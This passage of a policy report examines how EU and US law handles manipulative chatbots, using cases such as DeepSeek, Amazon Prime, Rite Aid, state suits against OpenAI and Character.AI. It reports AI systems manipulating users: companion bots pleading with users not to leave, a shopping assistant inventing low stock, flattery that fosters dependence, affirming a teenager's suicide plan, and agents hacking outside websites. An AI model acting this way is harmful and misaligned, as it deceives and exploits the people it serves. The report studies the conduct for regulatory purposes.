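A provider could also scan real conversations automatically. The difficulty is the same as in detecting uncommon emotions: most alarms can be false.

A hypothetical detector flags 95% of manipulative conversations (its *sensitivity*) and passes 99% of innocent ones (its *specificity*). A provider runs it on a billion conversations, of which 0.1% are manipulative.

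| | Manipulative | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 999 million |
| Flagged | 950,000 | 9.99 million |
| Not flagged | 50,000 | 989.01 million |

Only about one alarm in twelve is correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each alarm, the provider needs roughly 230 people working for a year. If the provider blocks every flagged conversation automatically, it interrupts almost ten million innocent ones.

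A better detector, with a specificity of 99.9%, would raise about a million false alarms, and roughly half of all its alarms would be correct. But it is hard to confirm that a detector is that accurate. Akbulut and colleagues checked the AI judge in their experiments against human ratings of 499 replies. Even if a detector made no mistakes on 499 innocent replies, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean six million false alarms in this example.

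A much larger share of the alarms would be correct if the search were narrow. Suppose the provider examines only replies to a user's goodbye, and 37.4% of them are manipulative, the average that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. In a million such replies, the same detector would raise about 355,000 correct alarms and 6,000 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be correct. This favours rules against specific tactics, at least where those tactics are common.

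To learn whether a chatbot regularly manipulates people, an authority can take a random sample of 100,000 conversations and may not need to find every manipulative one. The detector would flag about 1,100 of the sample, which one person could read in a week. That would be enough to estimate the rate of manipulation and find dozens of real examples, and it would expose far fewer private conversations than a search for every case.

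### Harm, vulnerable users and the effect of laws

Ethics rules explain much of the lack of evidence on harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, limited its scenarios to mild, legal harms and told participants the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and supplements for similar reasons.

Long-term evidence is also scarce. The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions after short conversations. It is weak evidence about the effects of talking to an AI companion every night for a year, because dependence might grow with use while an opinion formed in one conversation fades.

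Average effects can also hide serious effects on a few people. If a chatbot had no influence on 99% of its users but changed the decisions of half of the remaining 1%, the average shift would be half a percentage point. The experiment by Velez and colleagues could not have distinguished that from zero. Most of these studies recruited adults who take online surveys for pay, so their samples exclude children and are unlikely to include many people in a mental health crisis. These experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the groups that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects.

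No experiment has tested a law, but some have tested measures that a law might require. "Sponsored" labels made little difference to book choices, while limiting AI to human speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by about four points. But companies can respond to a law in ways that an experiment does not allow, for example by replacing a banned plea with a hook. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare the same apps before and after a law takes effect, or in places with and without it.

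## Enforcement of European consumer and platform law

The EU adopted the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in 2005, and member states have had to apply it since December 2007. It uses both precise bans and a broad duty of fairness against manipulative selling. No other European law has combined the two approaches for so long, though little of the experience with it concerns AI.

### Three layers in one directive

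The *blacklist* names practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, such as calling a product free when the customer has to pay for it. It had 31 entries in 2005, and legislators have added more since. An authority only has to show that the trader's conduct matches an entry.

The rules on *misleading and aggressive practices* are broader. A trader misleads consumers by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively or leaving out something important. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. An authority must also show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice held in a 2013 case, cited by Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, that false information is not enough without that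 likely effect.

The *general clause* covers the remaining practices. It forbids conduct that is likely to materially distort consumers' decisions and that falls short of professional diligence, meaning the care and honesty consumers can reasonably expect from a trader. The distortion test in the AI Act comes from this clause.

No layer requires harm beyond the distorted decision. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in a case involving UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He cancelled too late and paid two providers at once, which cost him about €18. The Court held that a wrong answer to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. The ruling matters for chatbots, which may give a different wrong answer to each customer.

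The blacklist bans traders from guilt-tripping a customer by saying that the trader's job or livelihood is in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. The chatbot in case B makes a similar appeal when it begs a user to stay, but it has no livelihood and may not be selling anything at that moment, so the entry probably doesn't apply. The theory of rules and standards predicts this kind of gap for precise rules.

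### The average consumer after Compass Banca

The directive's average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Judges decide how such a person would typically react, and they don't need a survey to do so. A practice that would fool only a very naive customer is lawful. The main exception applies when a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the decisions of only a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Judges then consider an average member of that group instead.

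Critics have long argued that real shoppers are less rational than this. The Court of Justice addressed the point in November 2024, in a case about the Italian bank Compass Banca. The bank offered personal loans together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, found that many thought they had to buy both. It wanted a seven-day gap between signing the two contracts. When the bank refused, the AGCM fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

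The Court accepted that cognitive biases, predictable errors in how people judge and choose, can impair even a reasonably careful person's decision. But an authority must establish that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation, and pointing to a known bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently.

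The other parts of the ruling also limit what authorities can do about subtle influence. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, explains that the Court treated the blacklist as exhaustive and found that the bank's practice was not on it. The Court also found that the joint offer was not in itself undue influence, because it involved no acts of pressure. The offer could still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they could not get the loan without the insurance.

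An authority could cite the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored books, to make distortion by a shopping assistant more plausible. It would still need evidence about the particular assistant and its customers.

The ruling was more generous on remedies, allowing an authority that has found a practice unfair to order a cooling-off period if no less restrictive measure would work as well. But the authority may not impose such a period on traders in general as a precaution. A similarly narrow order might require a retailer to connect its shopping assistant to live stock data. The retailer could keep the assistant, whereas a withdrawal under the AI Act would remove it.

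### Case C with a lie and without one

In case C, a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that only two kettles are left at a given price. The blacklist forbids traders to claim falsely that a product, or an offer on particular terms, will be available for only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. The assistant's claim was about quantity rather than time, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive places false stock claims under this entry, and "only two left at this price" suggests that the price will soon be gone. A court that read the entry strictly could disagree. The retailer could also argue that it never asked for the lie, although it did tell the assistant to raise the value of orders.

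If a case under the blacklist fails, one under the rule on misleading practices would probably succeed, because that rule expressly covers false information about a product's availability. An investigator can compare the chat log with the warehouse records. The authority has to prove that the claim was likely to sway an average shopper, not that this shopper would otherwise have bought the cheaper kettle.

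A retailer whose assistant invents a shortage would gain little by blaming the language model. In 2013 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as available only through it on certain dates. The hotels had promised the agency exclusivity but broke the promise. The Court held that a false claim can be misleading no matter how careful the trader was. The retailer is in a weaker position than the agency because it chose the assistant and wrote its instructions.

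The retailer has therefore very probably broken the directive, though a loss of forty euros may be too small for the AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply. The blacklist mainly means that the authority doesn't have to argue about the claim's likely effect.

Now suppose the assistant never lies. The shopper mentions that her mother-in-law is coming to stay and always criticises her kitchen. Each time she chooses the basic kettle, the assistant accurately says that reviewers find it ugly and asks whether her mother-in-law will notice. She buys the more expensive kettle.

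No blacklist entry clearly fits, and nothing the assistant said was false. An authority could call the practice aggressive for using undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Bringing up a painful subject again might count as pressure, but it is less clear that a shop has power over someone who can close the window. The authority could argue that knowing her worries gave the shop some power. Under the directive, authorities can also consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but having a critical relative probably would not.

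The authority would have to rely on the general clause and argue that an honest shop doesn't use a customer's family troubles to sell her a kettle. It would also have to show that the practice was likely to distort customers' buying decisions, and the result could depend on whose reaction the court considers. An average shopper might ignore the remark. As under the AI Act, the Commission's guidance lets authorities assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person it targeted, but it does not bind courts. The best evidence would be the retailer's own figures, if they showed that customers spent more when the assistant brought up something personal.

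An authority could win this case, but it would need more evidence and legal argument than for the false stock claim. The decision might also be of limited use against another retailer whose assistant exploits a different worry in different words.

### What the compliance figures can show

In 2022 a study for the European Commission examined 75 popular websites and apps and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them. In January 2023 the Commission published the results of a *sweep*, a coordinated check by national consumer authorities. The authorities checked 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one in 148 of them, or 37%. The figures differ partly because the study covered a much wider range of practices, and neither figure is a count of proven violations.

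In the sweep, 42 shops used fake countdown timers, 54 used design or wording to steer customers towards choices such as subscriptions or more expensive products, and 70 hid important information or made it hard to see. Fake timers are on the blacklist, while the other two practices usually need a case-by-case assessment. These counts do not show whether the blacklist works better, because nobody knows how many shops would use fake timers if they were legal. Fake timers were the least common of the three practices, but they may simply suit fewer shops. Some shops were still using fake timers fifteen years after the ban took effect.

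In its "fitness check" of October 2024, the Commission reviewed how the directive and two other consumer laws had worked from 2017 to 2023. It concluded that all three were still necessary and that relying on general principles had worked well in a varied digital market, but it found gaps and legal uncertainty. The European consumer organisation BEUC estimates in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year. That figure suggests a large problem but doesn't show whether the cause is vague law, missing entries on the blacklist or weak enforcement.

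There seems to be no EU-wide count of how often authorities rely on the blacklist rather than the general clause. Success rates under the two would also be easy to misread, because a sensible lawyer uses the blacklist whenever it applies, which leaves the new and disputed practices to the general clause. If authorities won 90% of blacklist cases and 60% of general-clause cases, the gap might only reflect harder cases under the general clause, not a more effective blacklist.

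A better test would follow a practice that legislators added to the blacklist, such as fake consumer reviews in 2022. Authorities could already pursue these reviews as misleading before the change. Researchers could compare how common they were before and after it, using a similar unlisted practice as a control. A fall might still come from publicity around the new law or from better software for detecting fake reviews.

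### Italian cases on chatbots

Italy has applied the directive's broad standards to general-purpose chatbots. The AGCM investigated China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral AI and the Turkish company behind the NOVA AI app because it suspected them of telling users too little about hallucinations. The law firm commentary *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) reports that the Mistral case rested on Articles 20, 21 and 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which contain the general clause and the rules on misleading actions and omissions. The AGCM therefore did not need the blacklist.

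The Mistral case moved fairly quickly. The AGCM opened it in June 2025, and Mistral offered commitments in July and added to them in October. In the DeepSeek case, one company supplied the app's basic algorithms and technical support, and the AGCM treated it as a trader. This suggests that a model's developer cannot always avoid responsibility under consumer law because another company runs the chatbot. But both DeepSeek companies belonged to the same group. An independent developer that sold its model to a retailer could more easily argue that it never dealt with the consumer.

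By 30 April 2026 the AGCM had closed all three cases. The companies promised clearer information about hallucinations, including on their websites and apps and before users buy or register, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. The commitments are binding. But the AGCM found no infringement and imposed no fines, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports.

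These cases are good evidence that a standard from 2005 can apply to a product unforeseen at the time, but weaker evidence that it can apply to manipulation. The AGCM objected to missing warnings, which an official can check by reading a website, and settlements don't show how a court would have ruled. Warnings may also have little effect, as in the experiment with sponsored books.

Italy acted against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, under data protection law. Its data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the app in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to Garante privacy's *AI*, at the time of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante found that Luka's later age checks were still deficient.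 It also opened a new investigation into how Luka had trained the underlying model. Luka's appeal against the decision was pending when the Garante announced the fine in May 2025.

The Garante could establish most of the breaches from documents and a look at the sign-up process, without having to prove that Replika manipulated anyone or made anyone dependent. It could also stop the service before deciding the whole case. The disadvantage is that a company can meet all of the Garante's demands and still run a chatbot that begs its adult users not to log off.

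### Deceptive design under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The prohibition is general and requires no proof of harm, and its wording would fit much chatbot behaviour.

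Article 25 is much narrower than its wording suggests because it applies only to online platforms, which are services that store their users' content and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A retailer that sells its own kettles is not a platform, and a private conversation with a chatbot usually spreads nothing to the public. Article 25 also exempts practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. Even if the shopping assistant in case C belonged to a large marketplace, its false stock claim would therefore fall under the directive rather than Article 25.

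In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for breaking Article 25. X's blue checkmark used to show that the company had verified an account, but X had sold it to anyone without meaningfully checking who they were. The rest of the fine concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data. The checkmark is a favourable case for a general clause, because an official can find out what users are supposed to infer from a badge and whether that inference is true.

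The Commission has instead relied on the Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duty for very large platforms to address addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached this duty, objecting to its endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The finding does not decide the case, and TikTok can reply to it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the Commission has also been examining such design at Snapchat.

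The Commission does not have to prove what happened to a particular teenager, just as it does not under the AI Act's duties on developers of the most capable models. But this approach works only against companies large enough to have the duty, and most companion apps are not platforms at all.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) combines a general duty with a list of practices. It would keep the directive's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its blacklist, and add new rules for digital business.

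The new Article 10 would prohibit any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would cover every trader with an online interface, not only platforms. A new part of the blacklist would ban specific designs outright. According to Stanciuc, Euronews counted ten, including pre-ticked extras, nagging pop-ups and false claims of low stock.

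The case against the false stock claim in case C would then no longer depend on whether "limited time" includes limited quantity. The true remarks about the mother-in-law would still need a case-by-case judgement, but an authority could argue that the assistant was likely to manipulate the shopper and would not have to show undue influence. Article 10 covers how traders operate an interface as well as how they design it, so it arguably applies to every reply the shop assistant gives, though the retailer might object that a sentence in a chat is not interface design.

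The proposal could also matter for case B. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write that it would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer's decision. An authority could then challenge pleas that keep a user in an app even if the user buys nothing. Sibony and colleagues also welcome the idea that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, but under the proposal's text a misfortune counts only if it is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

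The Commission would be able to add designs to the banned list without new legislation, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of a list. If chatbots replaced pleas with cliffhangers, for instance, officials could propose adding cliffhangers. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the limits of this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council.

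Others had wanted a stronger general clause. The DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project, proposed a duty of "digital professional diligence" that traders would breach by exploiting consumers' digital vulnerability. This duty would have suited the mother-in-law example well. The Commission's own impact assessment favoured a broad ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found that the proposed article covers only minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health data.

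The proposal addresses addictive features largely by requiring services to let users turn off functions that their makers designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and a separate one on children's safety are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding provisions of an EU legislative text. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the Digital Fairness Act still leaves too much work to users. The objection is fairly strong for companion chatbots, since the people most attached to one are probably the least likely to turn off the features that keep them using it. It is also unclear what an off switch would control if a chatbot's pleading with users to stay is behavior the model learned in training.

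The Commission also wants to enforce consumer law itself in large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Direct enforcement may change more than the new wording does, because the shops found using fake countdown timers in the 2023 sweep were already breaking a clear rule. Their main incentive to stop is a higher chance of getting caught. But a retailer that operates in only one country would still deal with its national authority.

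The Commission estimates that the measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). BEUC cites a figure of €7.9 billion for annual harm. The Commission's estimate includes the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal explains, so the two figures are not directly comparable and cannot be used to calculate how much harm the law would remove.

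Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal. Traders would have only twelve months to comply after it enters into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a timetable under which all of it would bind them by 2030 at the latest. Until the new rules apply, authorities will have to use the 2005 directive to handle shopping assistants and companion apps.

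## Enforcement of consumer protection in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main American law against manipulative selling, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It is far shorter than the European directive and has no blacklist. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. According to the FTC's *Commission Statement of Policy on the Scope of the Consumer Unfairness Jurisdiction*, Congress used general terms because it could not have drafted a complete list of unfair practices.

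Section 5 contains two tests, deception and unfairness. Both depend on what a business did to consumers, so the FTC can apply them to a chatbot without deciding whether it counts as an AI system, a companion or a shopping assistant.

### Deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it involves a false claim or an omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that matters to their decision to buy or use the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the practice actually injured anyone (Fair, 2019). The false stock figure in case C would almost certainly count as deceptive.

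Unfairness is harder to prove. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) sets out the three conditions that Congress wrote into the statute:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The Federal Reserve tells banks that the tests are independent, so a practice can fail either or both.

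Under the FTC's policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the many small losses from a trick like the one in case C could count. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act leave that question open. But emotional impact does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the FTC's statement. In case B, where the chatbot begs a user to stay, guilt at bedtime would probably not be enough, but damage to the user's health could be.

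The third condition requires roughly the comparison of harms and benefits that a legislator would make before banning a product, but only for a single practice. The FTC could argue that pleading with users to stay does more harm than good without having to show that chatbots do. That makes unfairness a fairly good fit for general-purpose systems, but harm can be difficult to prove. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava, a company that sold people's location data, because the agency had not adequately alleged that the sales were likely to injure anyone. The FTC had to add more detail before the case could continue.

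### Epic Games and Amazon

The FTC's largest cases on manipulative design concern buttons and menus. The FTC alleged that Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, used a confusing button layout that led players to buy things by accident with a single press. Children could also spend money without a parent's consent. According to the FTC, Epic locked customers out of their accounts when they disputed charges with their credit card companies, so they also lost access to things they had bought willingly.

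In December 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and to stop using dark patterns to charge people. PYMNTS's *FTC Says Epic Games Set to Refund $245 Million to Fortnite Players* gives a total of $520 million, which includes a separate $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The first refunds, worth more than $72 million, went out two years after the settlement.

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, the company's paid membership for delivery and other services. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their clear consent and then made it hard to leave. Cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages, and Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after the long Greek poem. Sunstein's suggestion that a service should be as easy to leave as to join would have covered this cancellation process without any theory of manipulation.

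In its case against Amazon over Prime subscriptions, the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online subscriptions, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). On 17 September 2025 the judge found that Amazon had broken at least part of the 2010 law, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025). Amazon settled eight days later, on the second day of a jury trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Alston & Bird (2025) say the trial was expected to last thirty days.

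Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to about 35 million customers, up to $51 each. At the current price of $139 a year, $51 covers a little over four months of membership.

The penalty depended on the narrower law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it has had much more trouble obtaining refunds through federal courts. The 2010 law carries penalties, and it requires companies to disclose specific information, get consent before charging customers and provide a simple way to cancel. This supports the prediction that authorities do better with rules against specific, recurring tricks, although the FTC has not used this law often. According to the National Law Review, the agency said Amazon's was only the third civil penalty under it.

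| Company | Conduct the FTC alleged | From practice to settlement | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Unwanted purchases through confusing buttons | About five years, 2017–2022 | $245 million in refunds, and no charges through dark patterns |
| Amazon | Enrolment without clear consent and obstructed cancellation | At least six years, 2019–2025 | $1 billion penalty, $1.5 billion in refunds and simpler cancellation |
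| Rite Aid | Careless use of facial recognition on customers | Eleven years, 2012–2023 | Five-year ban on using it for surveillance |

### Rite Aid's five-year ban

Enforcing a conduct rule can lead to a ban that applies to a single company. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. Between 2012 and 2020 the system often matched the wrong people, and employees then followed and sometimes humiliated them, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. The FTC said the errors especially affected Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers, as Murphy reports in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December 2023 and was banned from using facial recognition for five years.

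The FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable precautions when it used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. It did not argue that the technology was illegal for shops in general. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that the company would need a monitoring programme before using the technology for certain purposes later.

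This approach avoids the main drawback of a product ban because careful companies can keep using the technology. But it does not protect people from another careless company until the FTC investigates that company too. Rite Aid's ban came roughly three years after the alleged misuse ended, and the chain closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

An order against a chatbot company would need a narrower target than language models as a whole. The FTC could seek to bar a developer from offering companion characters to children, or from rewarding a model during training for keeping people online. Compliance with the second order would be harder to check, since inspectors would need access to training records.

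### The FTC's chatbot inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies tested their products' safety, limited harm to children and teenagers, and warned users and parents of the risks. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

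The inquiry had produced no public report or enforcement case by early December 2026, as far as the available record shows. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wanted the FTC to pay attention to a wider group of users. Their *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* raised the risks to older adults, whose emotional control and memory may have declined. This concern fits the unfairness test well, because a person with dementia may be less able to avoid an injury than other users.

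The FTC has since opened an investigation with different priorities. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). This followed disclosures that AI agents had hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing. The marketing documents might help the FTC bring a deception case about emotional dependence, but hacking seems to be its main concern, as it has been for the EU's AI Office.

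### The states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. In August 2025, 44 of them sent AI companies a joint letter warning that the companies would answer for knowingly harming children. That December, attorneys general wrote in another letter that flattering or delusional chatbot replies might break existing state laws. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

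On 14 October eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, gives dangerous medical advice and wins people's trust by pretending to care about them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sorts Arizona's claims into five groups:

1. OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings.
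2. It hid its use of human-like behaviour and flattery to make users dependent.
3. It designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
4. It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
5. It failed to secure its testing environments and concealed the resulting hacking incidents.

The second claim would let a court deal with manipulation without defining it. Arizona has to show that OpenAI concealed something that mattered to users' decisions, and it can look for evidence in design documents as well as conversations. But a company might be able to cure an omission by disclosing what it left out. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels did little to stop people from choosing sponsored books, and a notice that a chatbot is friendly by design may not help someone who is already attached to it.

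Montana's privacy law has a more precise rule. Without consent, companies may not use a design feature that significantly extends a minor's time on a service. For a younger child, a parent must give that consent. If the user in case B were a fifteen-year-old in Montana, the state could compare how long teenagers stay after a plea and after a plain "good night", without having to prove that the extra time harmed them.

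OpenAI answers that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). That average is compatible with serious overuse by a few. If 98% of teenagers used the chatbot for five minutes a day and 2% used it for five hours, the average would be about 11 minutes.

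The states are seeking civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could stop advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards. Although the suits concern conduct, some of these remedies could be broader than most product bans. OpenAI says it would prefer industry-wide policies to rules for one company. Its concern about competitors is reasonable, but a court can only issue orders to the companies in the case.

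### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Private suits have tested questions that government cases have not reached. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion platform Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that he died by suicide after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the platform's characters.

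In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app's design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expression in the app. Product status matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that they were speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

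Her distinction between design and expression would be hard to apply to the chatbot in case B. Rewarding a model for longer conversations looks like a design decision, but that reward may lead the model to produce the words "I need you", which look like expression.

The parties, along with several other families, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review these rulings. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits of its own, so another judge may well have to decide the same questions.

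In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. No court had ordered this large change, but lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity probably all contributed to it. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. The lawsuits may therefore have contributed to the bankruptcy, but they were not the only cause.

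Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's Office warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors because the company had adopted them voluntarily. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia later opposed the sale of users' data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

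A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the accounts of under-18s will not go to the buyer. The court scheduled its hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the companion service will continue under a new owner, and people with claims against the previous owner will have to seek payment in the bankruptcy.

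### Texas's intent test

Texas has a law specifically for AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI systems in the state in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties for a violation that the company cannot fix range from $80,000 to $200,000.

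The law covers any kind of AI, so it avoids the problem of classifying products. Its weakness is that it depends on intent, and hardly any company wants its chatbot to encourage suicide. If a chatbot trained on users' approval, like the models in Williams and Carroll's experiment, told a depressed teenager that his plan to die made sense, the developer could answer that it had only aimed to please its users.

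An effects test depends on whether harm was likely and whether the company could have prevented it. Under Section 5, the FTC could argue that the developer's training made serious injury likely, that a teenager in crisis could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the approval ratings did not outweigh it. Evidence that the company had ignored its own test results would greatly strengthen the FTC's case. Under the Texas Act, the same evidence would show that the company knew of the danger, but a court would still have to infer that the company intended the injury.

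Supporters of an intent test can argue that it gives developers certainty and leaves room for lawful uses. A novelist may ask a model to write a character who talks someone into a robbery, and a developer that feared liability for every bad effect might block all such requests. But an intent test protects fiction less precisely than a test of whether the developer took reasonable precautions. The EU's negotiators dropped a similar requirement while drafting the AI Act. Texas also keeps its general law on deceptive trade practices, which is likely to be more useful against a chatbot that harms people by accident.

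### Speed, deterrence and coverage

In these cases, enforcement came years after the conduct began. Investigations take time, and a company can usually continue the conduct while it contests the case. Delay matters more for chatbots than for subscriptions because the harm can include a death, not just a membership fee that can be refunded. Delay also makes proof harder, because a developer may have replaced the model several times before trial. Investigators would then need old versions and conversation records to show what the chatbot did at the time.

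Deterrence varies between companies. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement was roughly a day and a half of its 2024 revenue, and public figures do not show whether it exceeded what the practice earned. But for Character.AI, even the possibility of large judgments was a serious threat. Bankruptcy also limits what victims can collect.

Settlements also leave the law vague. Epic's order shows other game companies what the FTC objects to, but it does not establish what a court would forbid. Neither does Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. A company under an order has good reason to want its rivals to follow the same rules. WDBO's report notes that the settlement's safety measures bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

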